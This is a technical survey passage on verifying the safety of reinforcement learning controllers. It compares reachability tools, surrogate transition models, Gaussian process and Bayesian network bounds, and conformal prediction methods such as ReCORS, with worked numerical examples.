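The closed-loop methods described so far all need some description of how the environment behaves. Most assume that the policy is deterministic, takes the state itself as input and has no memory. In practice, many work only for a few state dimensions or a short horizon. The table compares these assumptions, and its last column gives the largest cases from the experiments described earlier.

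| Method | Transition function | Policy | What the policy sees | What the proofs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network verifiers | Not needed | Deterministic or stochastic | Any fixed list of inputs | One decision |
| Reachable sets (CORA) | Known | Deterministic | The state, or values computed from it | 12 dimensions for 50 decisions, or 4 for 500 from a smaller starting set |
| MOSAIC | Known and deterministic | Deterministic, with random faults | The state | 4 dimensions for 7 steps |
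| Bacci and Parker, 2022 | Known and deterministic | Stochastic | The state | 2 dimensions for 20 steps, or 4 for 7 |
| Predicate abstraction (Vinzent and colleagues) | Known, may be random | Deterministic | The state | Whole-number variables, unlimited time |
| Bacci and colleagues, 2021 | Known, with bounded disturbances | Deterministic | The state, with bounded sensor error | 6 dimensions, unlimited time |
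| Lyapunov barrier certificates (Mandal and colleagues) | Known | Deterministic | The state | 4 dimensions, unlimited time |

### Known transitions

A closed-loop method needs a transition function to work out what follows an action. Network verifiers don't need one, because they check only the action itself. This may help explain why they are so common. In the tool comparison by Marzari and colleagues, 14 of the 17 entries examine one decision at a time.

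The transition function doesn't have to be exact, however. Bacci and colleagues allow for a bounded disturbance, and Landers and Doryab describe Revel, a training method that needs only worst-case limits on the environment's behaviour.

In the one-number system, suppose the real actuator is g times as strong as the model assumes. The closed loop is then

s′ = s + g · u = (1 − 0.5g) · s.

The policy u = −0.5s is safe for any g from 0 to 4. At g = 4.2, the state changes sign and grows by 10% at every step, so a state that starts at 1 passes the limit of 1.2 on the second step. A proof for g = 1 therefore applies to the real system only if someone can show that g stays between 0 and 4.

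Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) call the difference between a system's modelled and real performance the sim2real gap. They treat it as a separate challenge for verification, because developers can rely on a proof from simulation only if they understand the gap. The gap can also change over time, for example as a car's brakes wear out, but Bacci and Parker assume the same transition function applies at every step.

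### A deterministic policy

Reachable sets include every possible outcome, however unlikely, and a softmax policy gives every action a probability above zero. In CartPole, such a policy could therefore push left at every step, which soon tips the pole over. If it pushes left with probability 0.01 each time, ten left pushes in a row have a probability of 10⁻²⁰, but the verifier must still reject the policy.

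Methods that calculate probabilities can give a more useful answer, but they must cover many more sequences. The inverted pendulum in Bacci and Parker's experiments has three actions, so six steps allow 3⁶ = 729 action sequences from a single starting state, before the tool splits any abstract states. Their interval Markov decision processes also require a finite set of actions, so they can't represent a policy that samples a steering angle from a continuous distribution.

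An engineer can avoid the problem by making the policy always take its most likely action. Ordinary verifiers then work, but the proof applies to a different policy, which may perform worse. Suppose a robot has to turn left in one corridor and right in another that looks identical to its sensors. A deterministic policy without memory makes the same turn in both, so it always gets one wrong. A policy that chooses at random will eventually get out of either corridor. Bacci and Parker list this kind of incomplete observation, adversarial environments and conflicting objectives as reasons to use stochastic policies.

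### Few dimensions and short horizons

Reachability tools can handle more state dimensions than grids can, but policies with many inputs are still difficult to verify. In 2020, Ivanov and colleagues observed that researchers had tested closed-loop verification only on fairly simple systems, such as those with low-dimensional inputs. No policy in the 2026 competition took more than 12 inputs, whereas a policy that takes in a small greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000.

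A short horizon is enough if the dangerous part of the task is short. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2024) gives the example of a drone that needs 50 steps to fly through a set of obstacles. The aim is to train a controller that is guaranteed to be safe for those 50 steps, using a neural network as the model of the drone's motion.

For a system that keeps running, it is hard to extend a short proof. Bacci and Parker's best bound for cruise control was a failure probability of 0.031 over seven steps. To apply this bound again, someone would have to show that the car is back in its starting set after the seventh step. Even if it always were, the bound for 100 consecutive stretches would be

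1 − 0.969¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96,

which says almost nothing about a policy that may be quite safe.

### What RAVE adds

*RAVE* relaxes the assumptions that the transition function is known and that the policy is deterministic. Wenbo Guo, Taesung Lee, Kevin Eykholt and Jiyong Jang presented it at a workshop on multi-agent security at NeurIPS 2023, a machine learning conference. According to the abstract, they relax both assumptions by adding two approximation strategies to existing verifiers. They report a proof that the technique guarantees a policy's safety at run time, and experiments on three reinforcement learning tasks in which the policy kept its task performance.

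The abstract does not describe how either approximation works, state the theorem's assumptions, or give names or numerical results for the three tasks, so the strength of the guarantee is hard to judge. If nothing is known about the transitions, no method can prove that the next state will be safe, because the environment could behave in a way not seen before. A guarantee needs a further assumption, such as a limit on the approximation's error or data that represent the conditions of deployment. Depending on that assumption, the guarantee might hold with certainty or only with high probability.

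The claim about task performance suggests that RAVE does more than inspect a finished policy, since inspection alone can't affect performance. It may block or replace unsafe actions, but this is unclear from the abstract.

Most reachability tools need both known transitions and a deterministic policy, as Landers and Doryab state, but earlier work had relaxed each requirement separately. Bacci and Parker verified stochastic policies in known environments. Gupta and Hwang (2020), in *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, addressed unknown transitions, but with a deterministic policy. Landers and Doryab explain that Gupta and Hwang trained a neural network to predict the transitions and computed reachable sets that allowed for an estimated range of prediction errors.

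Bacci and Parker also mention an earlier method that learns an approximation of the environment and gives a "probably approximately correct" guarantee, which holds up to a stated error with a stated probability. RAVE's distinctive claim is therefore that existing verifiers can handle both difficulties at once. Some later work still treats them separately. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) covers stochastic policies but starts from a known Markov decision process.

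### Policies with memory

A robot that can't tell two corridors apart could choose correctly in both if it remembered how it got there. Many policies use a recurrent neural network for this purpose. The network keeps a list of numbers called the hidden state, h, and updates it with each new observation, o:

hₜ = σ(W₁oₜ + W₂hₜ₋₁ + b),

where W₁, W₂ and b are trained weights and σ is a nonlinear function. The action then depends on hₜ, so the policy can respond differently to the same observation after different histories.

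A verifier can treat the hidden state as part of the system's state, but this adds many dimensions. With a hidden state of 64 numbers, the four-dimensional CartPole task would have 68 dimensions. Boxes also cause false alarms, because they include combinations of system state and hidden state that never occur.

For example, suppose the one-number policy remembers only the previous state, h, which is zero at the start, and applies u = −0.25h. From a start at 1, the state goes 1, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.3125 and continues towards zero. After one step, s and h both lie in [−1, 1]. A verifier that bounds them separately puts the next state in [−1.25, 1.25], which extends past the limit of 1.2. The state could pass that limit only if s were close to 1 and h close to −1, or the reverse. In every real run, s and h are equal at that point, so the true range is [−0.75, 0.75].

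Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, review earlier attempts to deal with memory. One method copies the network for each step, at a cost that grows exponentially with the horizon. Another converts the network into a finite model, which grows exponentially with the size of the hidden state. Their own tool, RNN-ProVe, learns which hidden states are possible:

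1. During training, record each state of the environment together with the policy's hidden state at that moment.
2. Train a classifier on these records to predict whether a given hidden state can occur in a given environment state.
3. For each environment state of interest, draw random hidden states, keep those that the classifier accepts, and count how many lead to an unwanted action.

The recorded histories take the place of a transition function, but the tool checks decisions one at a time and doesn't follow trajectories. To estimate a proportion to within ε with confidence 1 − δ, it needs at least

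ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

samples. For ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.0005, this is about 10,400. The full error margin also includes the classifier's measured error rate and the uncertainty in that measurement.

Marzari and Marchesini tested the tool on policies that steer an agent around obstacles on a grid. The table shows the average percentage of hidden states that led to an unwanted action. The slower method uses linear bounds with the same classifier. The times for RNN-ProVe cover only the final check, and its error margins have 99% confidence.

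| Grid | Linear bounds | Random hidden states, no classifier | RNN-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 1.43% (216 s) | 23.87% | 1.42% ± 1.0 (0.03 s) |
| 8 × 8 | 13.01% (1,051 s) | 21.24% | 13.37% ± 1.05 (0.02 s) |
| 16 × 16 | No result in 45 minutes | 4.94% | 0.79% ± 2.61 (0.02 s) |

On the smallest grid, sampling hidden states without the classifier gave a violation rate about 17 times as high as sampling with it, because most of the random states could never occur. An exact list of possible hidden states, available only for that grid, gave a violation rate of 1.44%.

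The guarantee is less convincing on the largest grid. Marzari and Marchesini report a violation rate below 1%, but the error margin allows a rate of up to 3.4%. Their theorem also limits the error only as a share of all hidden states, while the tool reports violations as a share of those the classifier accepts, which were about an eighth of the samples. If the classifier wrongly accepted 1% of all hidden states, the reported rate could be wrong by about 8 percentage points.

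RNN-ProVe also requires training to produce a wide enough variety of histories, and it works only with discrete states, observations and actions. CartPole would first need a grid or some other finite approximation.

Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, instead provide memory by reading a sequence of past observations together and learning which ones to give the most weight. A policy that reads the last 50 observations, each with four numbers, has 200 inputs. Exact solvers split ReLU networks into linear cases, but this doesn't work for transformers because they use softmax and multiply together values that both depend on the input. Marzari and colleagues include only one entry in their comparison that supports transformers, and they mark that entry as not ready for use on reinforcement learning policies.

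### Teams of agents

When several agents share an environment, the transition function depends on all their actions. Ten robots that can each be in 100 positions have 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ possible arrangements. In *Model Checking for Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Reactive Defense Methods*, Gross, Schmidl and colleagues (2023) note that there are generally too many states and transitions to build a single model of the whole system. They combine model checking closely with the trained agents, and report that this scales better than a naive approach.

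Marzari and Marchesini avoid the combined model by checking each agent separately. In one task, two agents have to push a box together, and an agent violates the requirement if it is in front of the box and doesn't push. On a 20 × 20 grid, RNN-ProVe gave a violation rate of 1.73%, with an error margin of 2.12 percentage points.

This figure describes only the worse agent, although the team fails if either agent does. The team's failure rate could be up to twice this figure with two agents, or ten times with ten.

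Separate checks can also miss harm that no agent causes alone. Two cars may each be right to enter an empty junction, but they will collide if they enter it together. Landers and Doryab expected in 2023 that many single-agent techniques would extend naturally to teams, though with more dimensions to handle. Marzari and colleagues are more cautious, and say it is an open question when separate checks are enough to guarantee a team's safety. They add that competing agents are even harder to verify, because the verifier must account for opponents' strategic responses.

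## Replacing unknown transitions with a learned model

When the transition function is unknown, a verifier can use a learned one, called a surrogate model, as long as its error is bounded. The surrogate is usually a neural network or a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty estimate with each prediction.

### The basic procedure

1. Record transitions from the real system. Each record holds a state, an action and the state that followed.
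2. Fit a surrogate f̂ that predicts the next state from the state and action.
3. Find a model error bound ε, so that the true next state lies within ε of the prediction, either always or with a stated probability.
4. At each step, compute the set of next states that the surrogate predicts, and enlarge it by ε in every direction.
5. Check the enlarged sets against the unsafe set with an ordinary verifier.

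In symbols, the enlarged sets are

R̂₀ = S₀, and R̂ₜ₊₁ = { f̂(s, π(s)) + e : s in R̂ₜ and |e| ≤ ε }.

If R̂ₜ contains every state the real system could be in at step t, then R̂ₜ₊₁ contains every state it could be in at step t+1. A "safe" verdict therefore applies to the real system, as long as ε is correct.

In the one-number system, suppose the surrogate is s + u and ε is 0.1. With the policy u = −0.5s, each step turns a set of radius r into one of radius 0.5r + 0.1. Starting at 1, the radius shrinks to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, and approaches 0.2. The verifier can therefore prove that the real system never passes 1.2 without having its exact transitions.

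The error bound must hold throughout the enlarged sets, which may extend outside the region the records cover. Further training can also move the policy into states the old policy never visited, so a new policy may need new data. Accuracy matters most in the coordinates that affect safety, and Ma and colleagues train their surrogate to be most accurate in those. If the state is a camera image, the surrogate can predict a compressed description of it instead.

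### How the error accumulates

A small error at each step can become a large one after many steps. Let eₜ be the distance between the real state and the surrogate's prediction after t steps from the same start. Let L be the closed loop's Lipschitz constant, which means that two states a distance d apart lead to next states at most L · d apart. At each step the existing gap grows by a factor of at most L, and the surrogate adds a new error of at most ε:

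eₜ₊₁ ≤ L · eₜ + ε.

Since e₀ = 0, the error is at most ε after one step, ε(1 + L) after two and ε(1 + L + L²) after three. After K steps,

e_K ≤ ε(1 + L + … + L^(K−1)) = ε(L^K − 1)/(L − 1).

If L = 1, the sum is simply Kε. The table gives the bound for ε = 0.01.

| Lipschitz constant L | After 20 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 0.02 | below 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 1.1 | 0.57 | 11.6 |

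The error never exceeds ε/(1 − L) when L is below 1, because the policy brings nearby states closer together. A more accurate surrogate helps little when L is above 1. With L = 1.1, for example, reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 only delays an error of 11.6 from step 50 to step 74.

The calculation can use the Lipschitz constant of either the real closed loop or the learned one. The learned loop is more convenient because its equations are available, but ε must then hold at the states the real system visits.

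A loose estimate of L can make the bound useless. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of sum and limits L to L_f(1 + L_π), where L_f and L_π are the constants of the transition function and the policy. In the one-number system, L_f is 2, because changing both the state and the action by d can change the next state by 2d. L_π is 0.5, so the formula gives L ≤ 3, although the true value is 0.5. With L = 3 and ε = 0.01, the error bound after ten steps is 295 instead of 0.02. As with boxes, the separate constants don't account for the action partly cancelling the state. *From Global to Local* (2026) instead uses samples to estimate how far trajectories move apart.

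A verifier that enlarges sets step by step doesn't need L. It can also give tighter bounds in regions where the policy brings states closer together, because the formula applies the worst value of L everywhere. The formula still helps to judge in advance how long a horizon a surrogate can support.

### When outcomes are random

For random transitions, the usual measure of error is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If, from every state, the next-state distributions of the real and learned closed loops are at most ε apart, the two loops' probabilities of failing within H steps differ by at most Hε. Reinforcement learning researchers call this kind of result the simulation lemma.

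The proof starts the real and learned systems in the same state. Their next-state distributions share at least 1 − ε of their probability, so we can pair the random outcomes so that both systems move to the same next state with at least that probability. One system can fail without the other only if they separate, and the chance that they separate within H steps is at most Hε.

For example, the faulty one-number policy applies the wrong sign with probability 0.1. Suppose this probability is 0.09 in a surrogate learned from data, so ε = 0.01. The worst-case failure probability over three steps in the surrogate is 0.09. By the lemma, the real failure probability is at most 0.09 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.12, which is slightly above the true value of 0.1.

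The lemma also holds for stochastic policies. Anyone with the policy's weights can calculate its action probabilities, so only the transitions contribute to ε. Averaging over actions can't make the error larger than the worst action's error.

This bound grows in proportion to the horizon and doesn't involve L, but total variation is a very strict measure. If the real system always moves to 0.50 and the surrogate always predicts 0.51, the distance between them is 1, the maximum. Noise reduces the distance by making the distributions overlap. If both have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the same prediction error gives a distance of about 0.04. Even then, the bound becomes useless after 25 steps, when Hε reaches 1. To keep the added failure probability below 0.001 over 1,000 steps, ε would have to be below one in a million.

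### Why data alone cannot bound the error

Suppose the one-number system behaves as expected except when the state is between 0.70 and 0.71, where a mechanical fault throws it far outside the safe range. This band makes up 0.5% of the interval [−1, 1]. A hundred transitions from random starting states have a 61% chance of all missing it. A surrogate could then match every recorded transition exactly, and the verifier would certify a policy as safe even though it fails from one start in 200.

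A worst-case error bound therefore needs an assumption about how the system behaves between the records. The simplest is a limit on how steeply it can change from one state to another. Suppose every state is within 0.05 of a noise-free record, the surrogate matches all the records, and neither the true closed loop nor the learned one has a slope above 1. Between a state and its nearest record, each can change by at most 0.05, so they differ by at most 0.1. In one dimension, 20 evenly spaced records cover [−1, 1]. In twelve dimensions, the same spacing would take 20¹² records, or about four quadrillion.

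### Gaussian process regression

A Gaussian process makes better use of each record because it assumes a particular kind of smoothness. The assumption takes the form of a kernel, κ(x, x′), which sets how closely the function's values at two inputs are related. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

κ(x, x′) = exp(−|x − x′|² / 2ℓ²),

where ℓ is a length scale. Given n recorded inputs and a list y of measured outputs, the prediction μ and the uncertainty σ at a new input x are

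μ(x) = kᵀ(K + vI)⁻¹y
σ²(x) = κ(x, x) − kᵀ(K + vI)⁻¹k.

The matrix K contains the kernel values between recorded inputs, k contains those between x and each recorded input, v is the assumed noise variance, and I is the identity matrix. With a single record, ℓ = 1 and v = 0.01, the uncertainty is 0.10 at the recorded input, 0.48 half a unit away and 1.00 three units away. The formula for σ doesn't contain y, so a surprising measurement changes the prediction but not the uncertainty, unless someone adjusts the kernel.

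To turn σ into an error bound, Skovbekk, Laurenti and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression*, use an existing theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true function f satisfies

|μ(x) − f(x)| ≤ β · σ(x) for every x in the region, where β = B + R√(2(Γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

R describes the size of the measurement noise, Γ is an upper limit on how much can be learned about the function from the data, and B is an upper limit on the function's complexity. The theorem sets v to 1 + 2/n. With 1,000 records, a noise level of 0.01, δ = 0.05 and the paper's limit on Γ, the second term of β is about 0.37. B can't be smaller than the function's largest value, so B adds at least 1 to β if the next state can be as large as 1.

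B is an upper bound on the function's norm. The theorem covers functions that can be built from copies of the kernel centred at different points, f(x) = c₁κ(x, x₁) + c₂κ(x, x₂) + …, and limits of such sums. The norm of a finite sum is the square root of the total of cᵢcⱼκ(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs i and j. A function that wiggles rapidly has a large norm even if its values are small. With a squared exponential kernel, a function with a sudden jump isn't in this family, however large B is. This rules out the faulty band in the earlier example, but it also rules out a walking robot whose velocity jumps when its foot hits the ground.

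No finite amount of data can confirm the norm bound B. Prajapat and colleagues assume B is known. Skovbekk and colleagues instead propose calculating it by dividing the function's largest absolute value by the square root of the smallest kernel value in the region. This formula isn't valid in general, because faster oscillation can increase a function's norm without increasing its largest absolute value. For example, on the interval [0, 1], with the squared exponential kernel and ℓ = 1, the absolute value of f(x) = κ(x, 0) − κ(x, 1) never exceeds 0.39. The formula gives a bound of 0.51, but the norm is 0.89.

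Their guarantees therefore also depend on an assumed B. In a wide region, the smallest kernel value is close to zero and the formula gives a very large number, which is probably enough for most physical systems. The assumption is riskier in their largest experiment, where they calculate the constants separately for each small region.

Collecting the records can also be dangerous, because the system must visit states not yet shown to be safe. Prajapat and colleagues start from a set of states known to be safe. Their agent follows a plan only if the plan avoids harm and returns to the safe set under every transition function within the error bounds. Among those plans, it looks for one that could reach states where the surrogate's error bounds are still wide. New records tighten the bounds, so more plans qualify. Prajapat and colleagues tested the method on car racing and drone navigation. A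 shield can use similar bounds to block individual actions at run time.

### From a Gaussian process to a finite model

Skovbekk and colleagues divide the state space into cells and fit a separate Gaussian process for each action and each coordinate of the next state. For each cell, they compute a set containing all the predicted next states and find the largest uncertainty in the cell. They then compare the predictions with every cell the system might enter.

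Suppose the predictions from one cell fill the interval [0.30, 0.42], and the target cell is [0.2, 0.5]. Every prediction is at least 0.08 from the target's edges, so the system lands in the target unless the surrogate is wrong by more than 0.08. If the theorem bounds the error by 0.08 with 95% confidence, the transition gets a probability between 0.95 and 1, and a move into the neighbouring cell, [0.5, 0.8], gets a probability between 0 and 0.05. If the predictions cross the border between two cells, both transitions get the uninformative range from 0 to 1.

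The result is an interval Markov decision process like those of Bacci and Parker, but the ranges here come mainly from ignorance about the transitions. The real system is deterministic, and only the measurements are noisy. A model checker sorts the cells into those that meet the specification, those that don't, and those for which the ranges are too wide to tell.

On a two-dimensional linear system, the probability ranges computed from 100 records were on average 48 times as wide as those computed from the true equations, compared with 24 times for 500 records and 16 times for 2,000. Computation took 2.9 seconds with 100 records and 140 seconds with 2,000. The time needed to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of records.

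The largest experiment modeled a vehicle with only three state dimensions, two for position and one for heading. The vehicle had to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle, and if it entered a restricted zone, it had to visit a second area before the goal. Skovbekk and colleagues used 100,000 records, but to save time they fitted the model for each region to only the 1,000 nearest records. Twelve rounds of refinement increased the number of cells from 280 to 309,092 and took 35 hours. By the end, 49.3% of the state space had a guaranteed success probability above 95%, and 26.4% was guaranteed not to reach that level. The remaining 24.3% was undecided, down from 61.1% before refinement.

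### Bayesian neural networks

An ordinary neural network gives a single prediction with no estimate of its uncertainty. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, called the posterior, which describes how plausible different weights are given the data. Different plausible weights give different predictions, and the spread of these predictions indicates how uncertain the prediction is.

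Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic reach-avoid for Bayesian neural networks*, verify policies against such a surrogate. Their method divides the state space into cells and works backwards from the goal, computing for each cell a lower bound on the probability of reaching the goal without entering an unsafe state. They tested it on a simulated object that has to move around obstacles and whose state consists of two position and two velocity coordinates. Certifying 50 steps took six hours on 90 logical processor cores. On the simplest layout, one policy succeeded in 79% of simulated runs, and its bound averaged 0.21 over the state space. A policy chosen to maximise the bound succeeded in 94% of runs, and its bound averaged 0.79.

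These bounds describe the learned posterior, not the real system. Exact posteriors are impractical to compute, so Wicker and colleagues compared two approximations. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws samples that approach the true posterior as their number grows. Variational inference fits a simpler distribution and tends to underestimate uncertainty, which can make a policy look safer. On the same layout, variational inference gave 5 to 10 times less uncertainty about the transitions than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and a bound 1.88 times as high. The policies were not identical, with success rates of 83% and 79%, but Wicker and colleagues attribute the higher bound to the lower uncertainty.

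The calculation also differs from reality because it draws new weights from the posterior at every step, as if the laws of motion changed each time. Suppose the posterior gives a 10% probability that a car's brakes are weak, and the car crashes only if they are weak at three steps in a row. Redrawing the weights gives a crash probability of 0.1³ = 0.001. Real brakes are either weak throughout or not at all, so the probability should be 0.1.

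The finite model of Skovbekk and colleagues has a similar problem because it multiplies the limits on learning error at successive steps. If a failure requires two unlikely transitions, each with an upper limit of 0.05 on its probability, the model gives an upper limit of 0.0025 for the failure. But one misleading dataset could cause both errors, and the theorem then guarantees only a limit of 0.05. Enlarging every set by β · σ avoids this problem because a single δ covers all the steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sets are correct at every step.

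### Training a policy against a neural surrogate

If the surrogate is an ordinary ReLU network, a network verifier can analyse K steps of the closed loop as one deep network. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik) uses α,β-CROWN to bound this network's outputs, and trains the policy so that the bounds satisfy the safety condition.

Training begins with a policy from an existing safe reinforcement learning method. The first goal is to prove safety for one step, then for two, and so on, with a penalty whenever the bounds overlap the unsafe set. The method keeps a list of starting regions that came close to failing at earlier steps and keeps training on them, so that progress on later steps doesn't undo earlier proofs. To save time and memory, it computes bounds for a few steps at a time and starts each new calculation from the box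 produced by the last. On one starting region of a quadrotor task, this cut the time for 20 rounds of training at eight steps from 404 seconds to 50.

If some starting regions still fail, the method trains additional policies for them. The system then chooses a policy according to its starting state. On the three-dimensional quadrotor task, a single policy was provably safe from 74.7% of the starting regions, and several policies together covered all of them.

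The table shows the longest horizon for which each method was provably safe from every starting state. The last column gives the best result among five other safe reinforcement learning methods on each task.

| Task | State dimensions | Hidden neurons in the surrogate | Steps proved | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 16 | 80 | 8 |
| Avoiding moving obstacles in a car | 4 | 20 | 50 | 13 |
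| Quadrotor in a plane, fixed obstacles | 6 | 12 | 50 | 14 |
| Quadrotor in a plane, moving obstacles | 6 | 12 | 50 | 8 |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | 32 | 15 | 4 |

The quadrotor policies act every 0.02 seconds, so these proofs cover one second of flight in two dimensions and 0.3 seconds in three. The five other methods don't train against a verifier, so a short proof doesn't mean that their policies usually fail. In lane following, all five were safe from at least 99.9% of sampled starts over 500 steps. The new policies were safe from every sampled start on all five tasks, but their average reward in lane following was lower, at 214 compared with 383 for the best other method. Rewards were much closer on the remaining tasks.

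All these proofs assume that the small surrogate network is the transition function. Wu and colleagues say that such networks can represent many systems exactly or approximately, but they give no bound on the difference between their networks and the equations of motion. There must be some difference, because a quadrotor's acceleration depends on the sine and cosine of its angle, while a ReLU network is piecewise linear.

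Some obstacles in the planar task are only 0.1 wide. By the accumulation formula, with an error of 0.001 per step and L = 1, the real quadrotor could be 0.05 away from its predicted state after 50 steps. With the same per-step error and L = 1.1, the bound is 1.16, more than ten times the width of those obstacles. Neither the true error nor L is known here, so it is unclear whether the proofs hold for the original equations.

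Because the equations for these tasks are available, someone could add the missing error bound by bounding the difference between each network and its equations over the whole region. They could then repeat the verification with sets enlarged to account for that difference, although the proofs might cover fewer steps. For a physical drone, the equations are also approximate, and records from calm days are of little use for predicting flight in strong wind. The error bound would have to come from flights in the conditions where the drone will operate, for instance through conformal prediction, the statistical method that Ma and colleagues combine with reachability analysis.

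## Bounding the model's error from sampled trajectories

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to bound its next one. It requires only that the past cases and the new case be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent samples from the same distribution meet this condition. Gaussian process bounds, by contrast, assume that the transition function is smooth.

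### Split conformal prediction

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a widely used version that keeps the data for fitting the model separate from the data for measuring its errors:

1. Divide the records into a training set and a calibration set of n cases.
2. Fit a model f̂ of any kind to the training set.
3. Calculate the model's error on each calibration case, and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
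4. Choose a tolerated miss rate α. Let q be the error in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
5. For a new input x, predict the interval from f̂(x) − q to f̂(x) + q.

The interval contains the true value with probability at least 1 − α. For example, with n = 1,000 and α = 0.1, q is the 901st smallest error. The new case's error is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in a ranking of all the errors, so the probability that it is among the lowest 901 is 901/1,001, or just over 90%.

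The interval is valid even if the model is poor, but it will be wide. A small α requires many calibration cases. If there are fewer than 1/α − 1 of them, the position in step 4 is past the end of the list and the interval is infinitely wide.

The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases, so some calibration sets make q too small. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, note that the coverage for a given calibration set follows a beta distribution. With 1,000 calibration cases and α = 0.1, this coverage is between about 88% and 92% for 19 out of 20 sets.

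### From single steps to a whole trajectory

Successive states in one run depend on each other, so they are not exchangeable, but separate runs are exchangeable if their starting states are independent samples. Each calibration case is therefore a whole trajectory. The surrogate starts from the same state as the real run and follows the policy for K steps on its own predictions, which gives one error per step. These errors already include any accumulation, so the verifier doesn't need a Lipschitz constant to estimate it.

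Each step t has its own radius, and together the radii form a tube around the predicted trajectory. The real trajectory can leave the tube at any step. By the union bound, the probability that it does so at least once is no more than the sum of the probabilities for each step. Limiting the probability at each of the K steps to α/K therefore keeps the total from exceeding α.

Dividing α evenly among the steps means that longer trajectories require more calibration data. For 50 steps and α = 0.1, each step's miss rate is 0.002, and with 1,000 calibration trajectories the radius at each step is the second largest error at that step. With 100 steps, the radius is the largest error, and with more than 100 it is infinite.

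Cleaveland and colleagues avoid the division by K by giving each trajectory a single score,

R = max(w₁R₁, w₂R₂, …, w_K R_K),

where Rₜ is the error at step t and the weights w are positive and add up to 1. Conformal prediction then gives one limit C for the score at the full miss rate α, and the radius at step t is C/wₜ.

The weights matter because errors usually grow over time. Suppose the errors are typically 0.01 at the first step and 0.04 at the second. With equal weights, the second error determines the score, and both steps get a radius of at least 0.04. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 make both weighted errors 0.008, so the first radius can be a quarter of the second. An optimiser chooses the weights on a separate set of trajectories, because the guarantee would fail if the same trajectories set both the weights and C. In tests that predicted pedestrians' paths and an F-16's altitude, this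 method gave much smaller regions than the union bound.

### How ReCORS checks a policy

ReCORS, which Ma and colleagues published in February 2026, uses such a tube to check a policy in an environment with unknown and possibly random transitions:

1. Train a neural network as the surrogate, and fix the policy.
2. Run the policy in the real environment to collect calibration trajectories, and compute the radius of the tube at each step.
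3. Draw new starting states. From each one, let the surrogate predict the trajectory, and put the tube around it.
4. Count the starting state as verified if no part of the tube overlaps the unsafe set.
5. Use the share of verified starts to bound the share in the whole starting distribution.

The surrogate makes a single prediction even if the environment is random, so the tube has to cover both the randomness and the surrogate's errors. ReCORS assumes a deterministic policy, but the calibration doesn't require one. If a stochastic policy produced the trajectories, its random choices would widen the tube.

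ReCORS follows individual starting states instead of sets, so it needs no grid and has no wrapping effect. If the specification only limits single coordinates, step 4 is a simple comparison for each coordinate. For more complicated specifications, Ma and colleagues suggest a network verifier such as α,β-CROWN.

Step 5 relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the share in a random sample is likely to be from the true share. If V of N sampled starts are verified, then with confidence at least 1 − δ the true share p satisfies

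p ≥ V/N − √(ln(2/δ) / (2N)).

The paper's Theorem 1 combines this with the tube's miss rate:

P(safe for K steps) ≥ (V/N − √(ln(2/δ) / (2N))) · (1 − α) · (1 − δ).

### Training for a narrow tube

A wide tube causes false alarms, so ReCORS trains the surrogate and the policy with verification in mind. The surrogate's loss gives more weight to errors in coordinates that affect safety. Each constraint multiplies a coordinate's weight by 1 + s/l, where s is the constraint's slope in that coordinate and l is the size of the constraint's limit. In CartPole, where the pole may tilt by up to 0.2 radians and the cart may move up to 2.4 metres, this gives the angle a weight of 1 + 1/0.2 = 6 and the position a weight of about 1.4. The two velocities have no limits and keep a weight of 1.

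The policy's loss has three parts. The first is an ordinary reinforcement learning loss, which encourages high reward. The second trains another network to predict how wide the error interval should be for each state and action, penalising wide intervals and coverage below 1 − α. This network replaces conformal prediction during training, because conformal prediction sorts the errors and picks one, which doesn't give a useful gradient.

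The third part penalises the worst safety violation within the predicted intervals, over all steps and a fixed set of starting states. It also includes a term meant to reward trajectories that become safer over time, but the printed formula has the opposite effect, apparently because of a sign error. Training begins with a short horizon and adds a step whenever the policy meets the safety and coverage targets, or after a set number of training rounds.

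### What ReCORS could verify

Ma and colleagues tested ReCORS in seven settings: CartPole, lane following, three drone tasks, and two tasks from a standard safety benchmark. The largest was a car with 72 observed values. They used 1,000 calibration trajectories and 2,000 new ones for verification, with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. When they used the trajectory score, they used 100 of the calibration trajectories to choose the weights. They compared ReCORS with five other safe reinforcement learning methods and applied the same conformal check to all of them.

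In CartPole, none of the other methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps, while ReCORS had one through at least 50, or 2.5 seconds at 0.05 seconds per step. CORA's proof for a different CartPole policy covered ten seconds with certainty, but it required the equations of motion. The ReCORS guarantee also applies to a narrow range of starts, with the position, angle and both velocities within 0.05 of zero.

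On two of the drone tasks, RESPO and CRPO had guarantees over horizons about as long as those of ReCORS, but only because their drones had learned to stay almost still, and they earned much less reward. In several other settings, some methods earned more reward than ReCORS but were much less safe. In the HalfCheetah running task, for example, CRPO earned more reward than ReCORS but was the least safe method.

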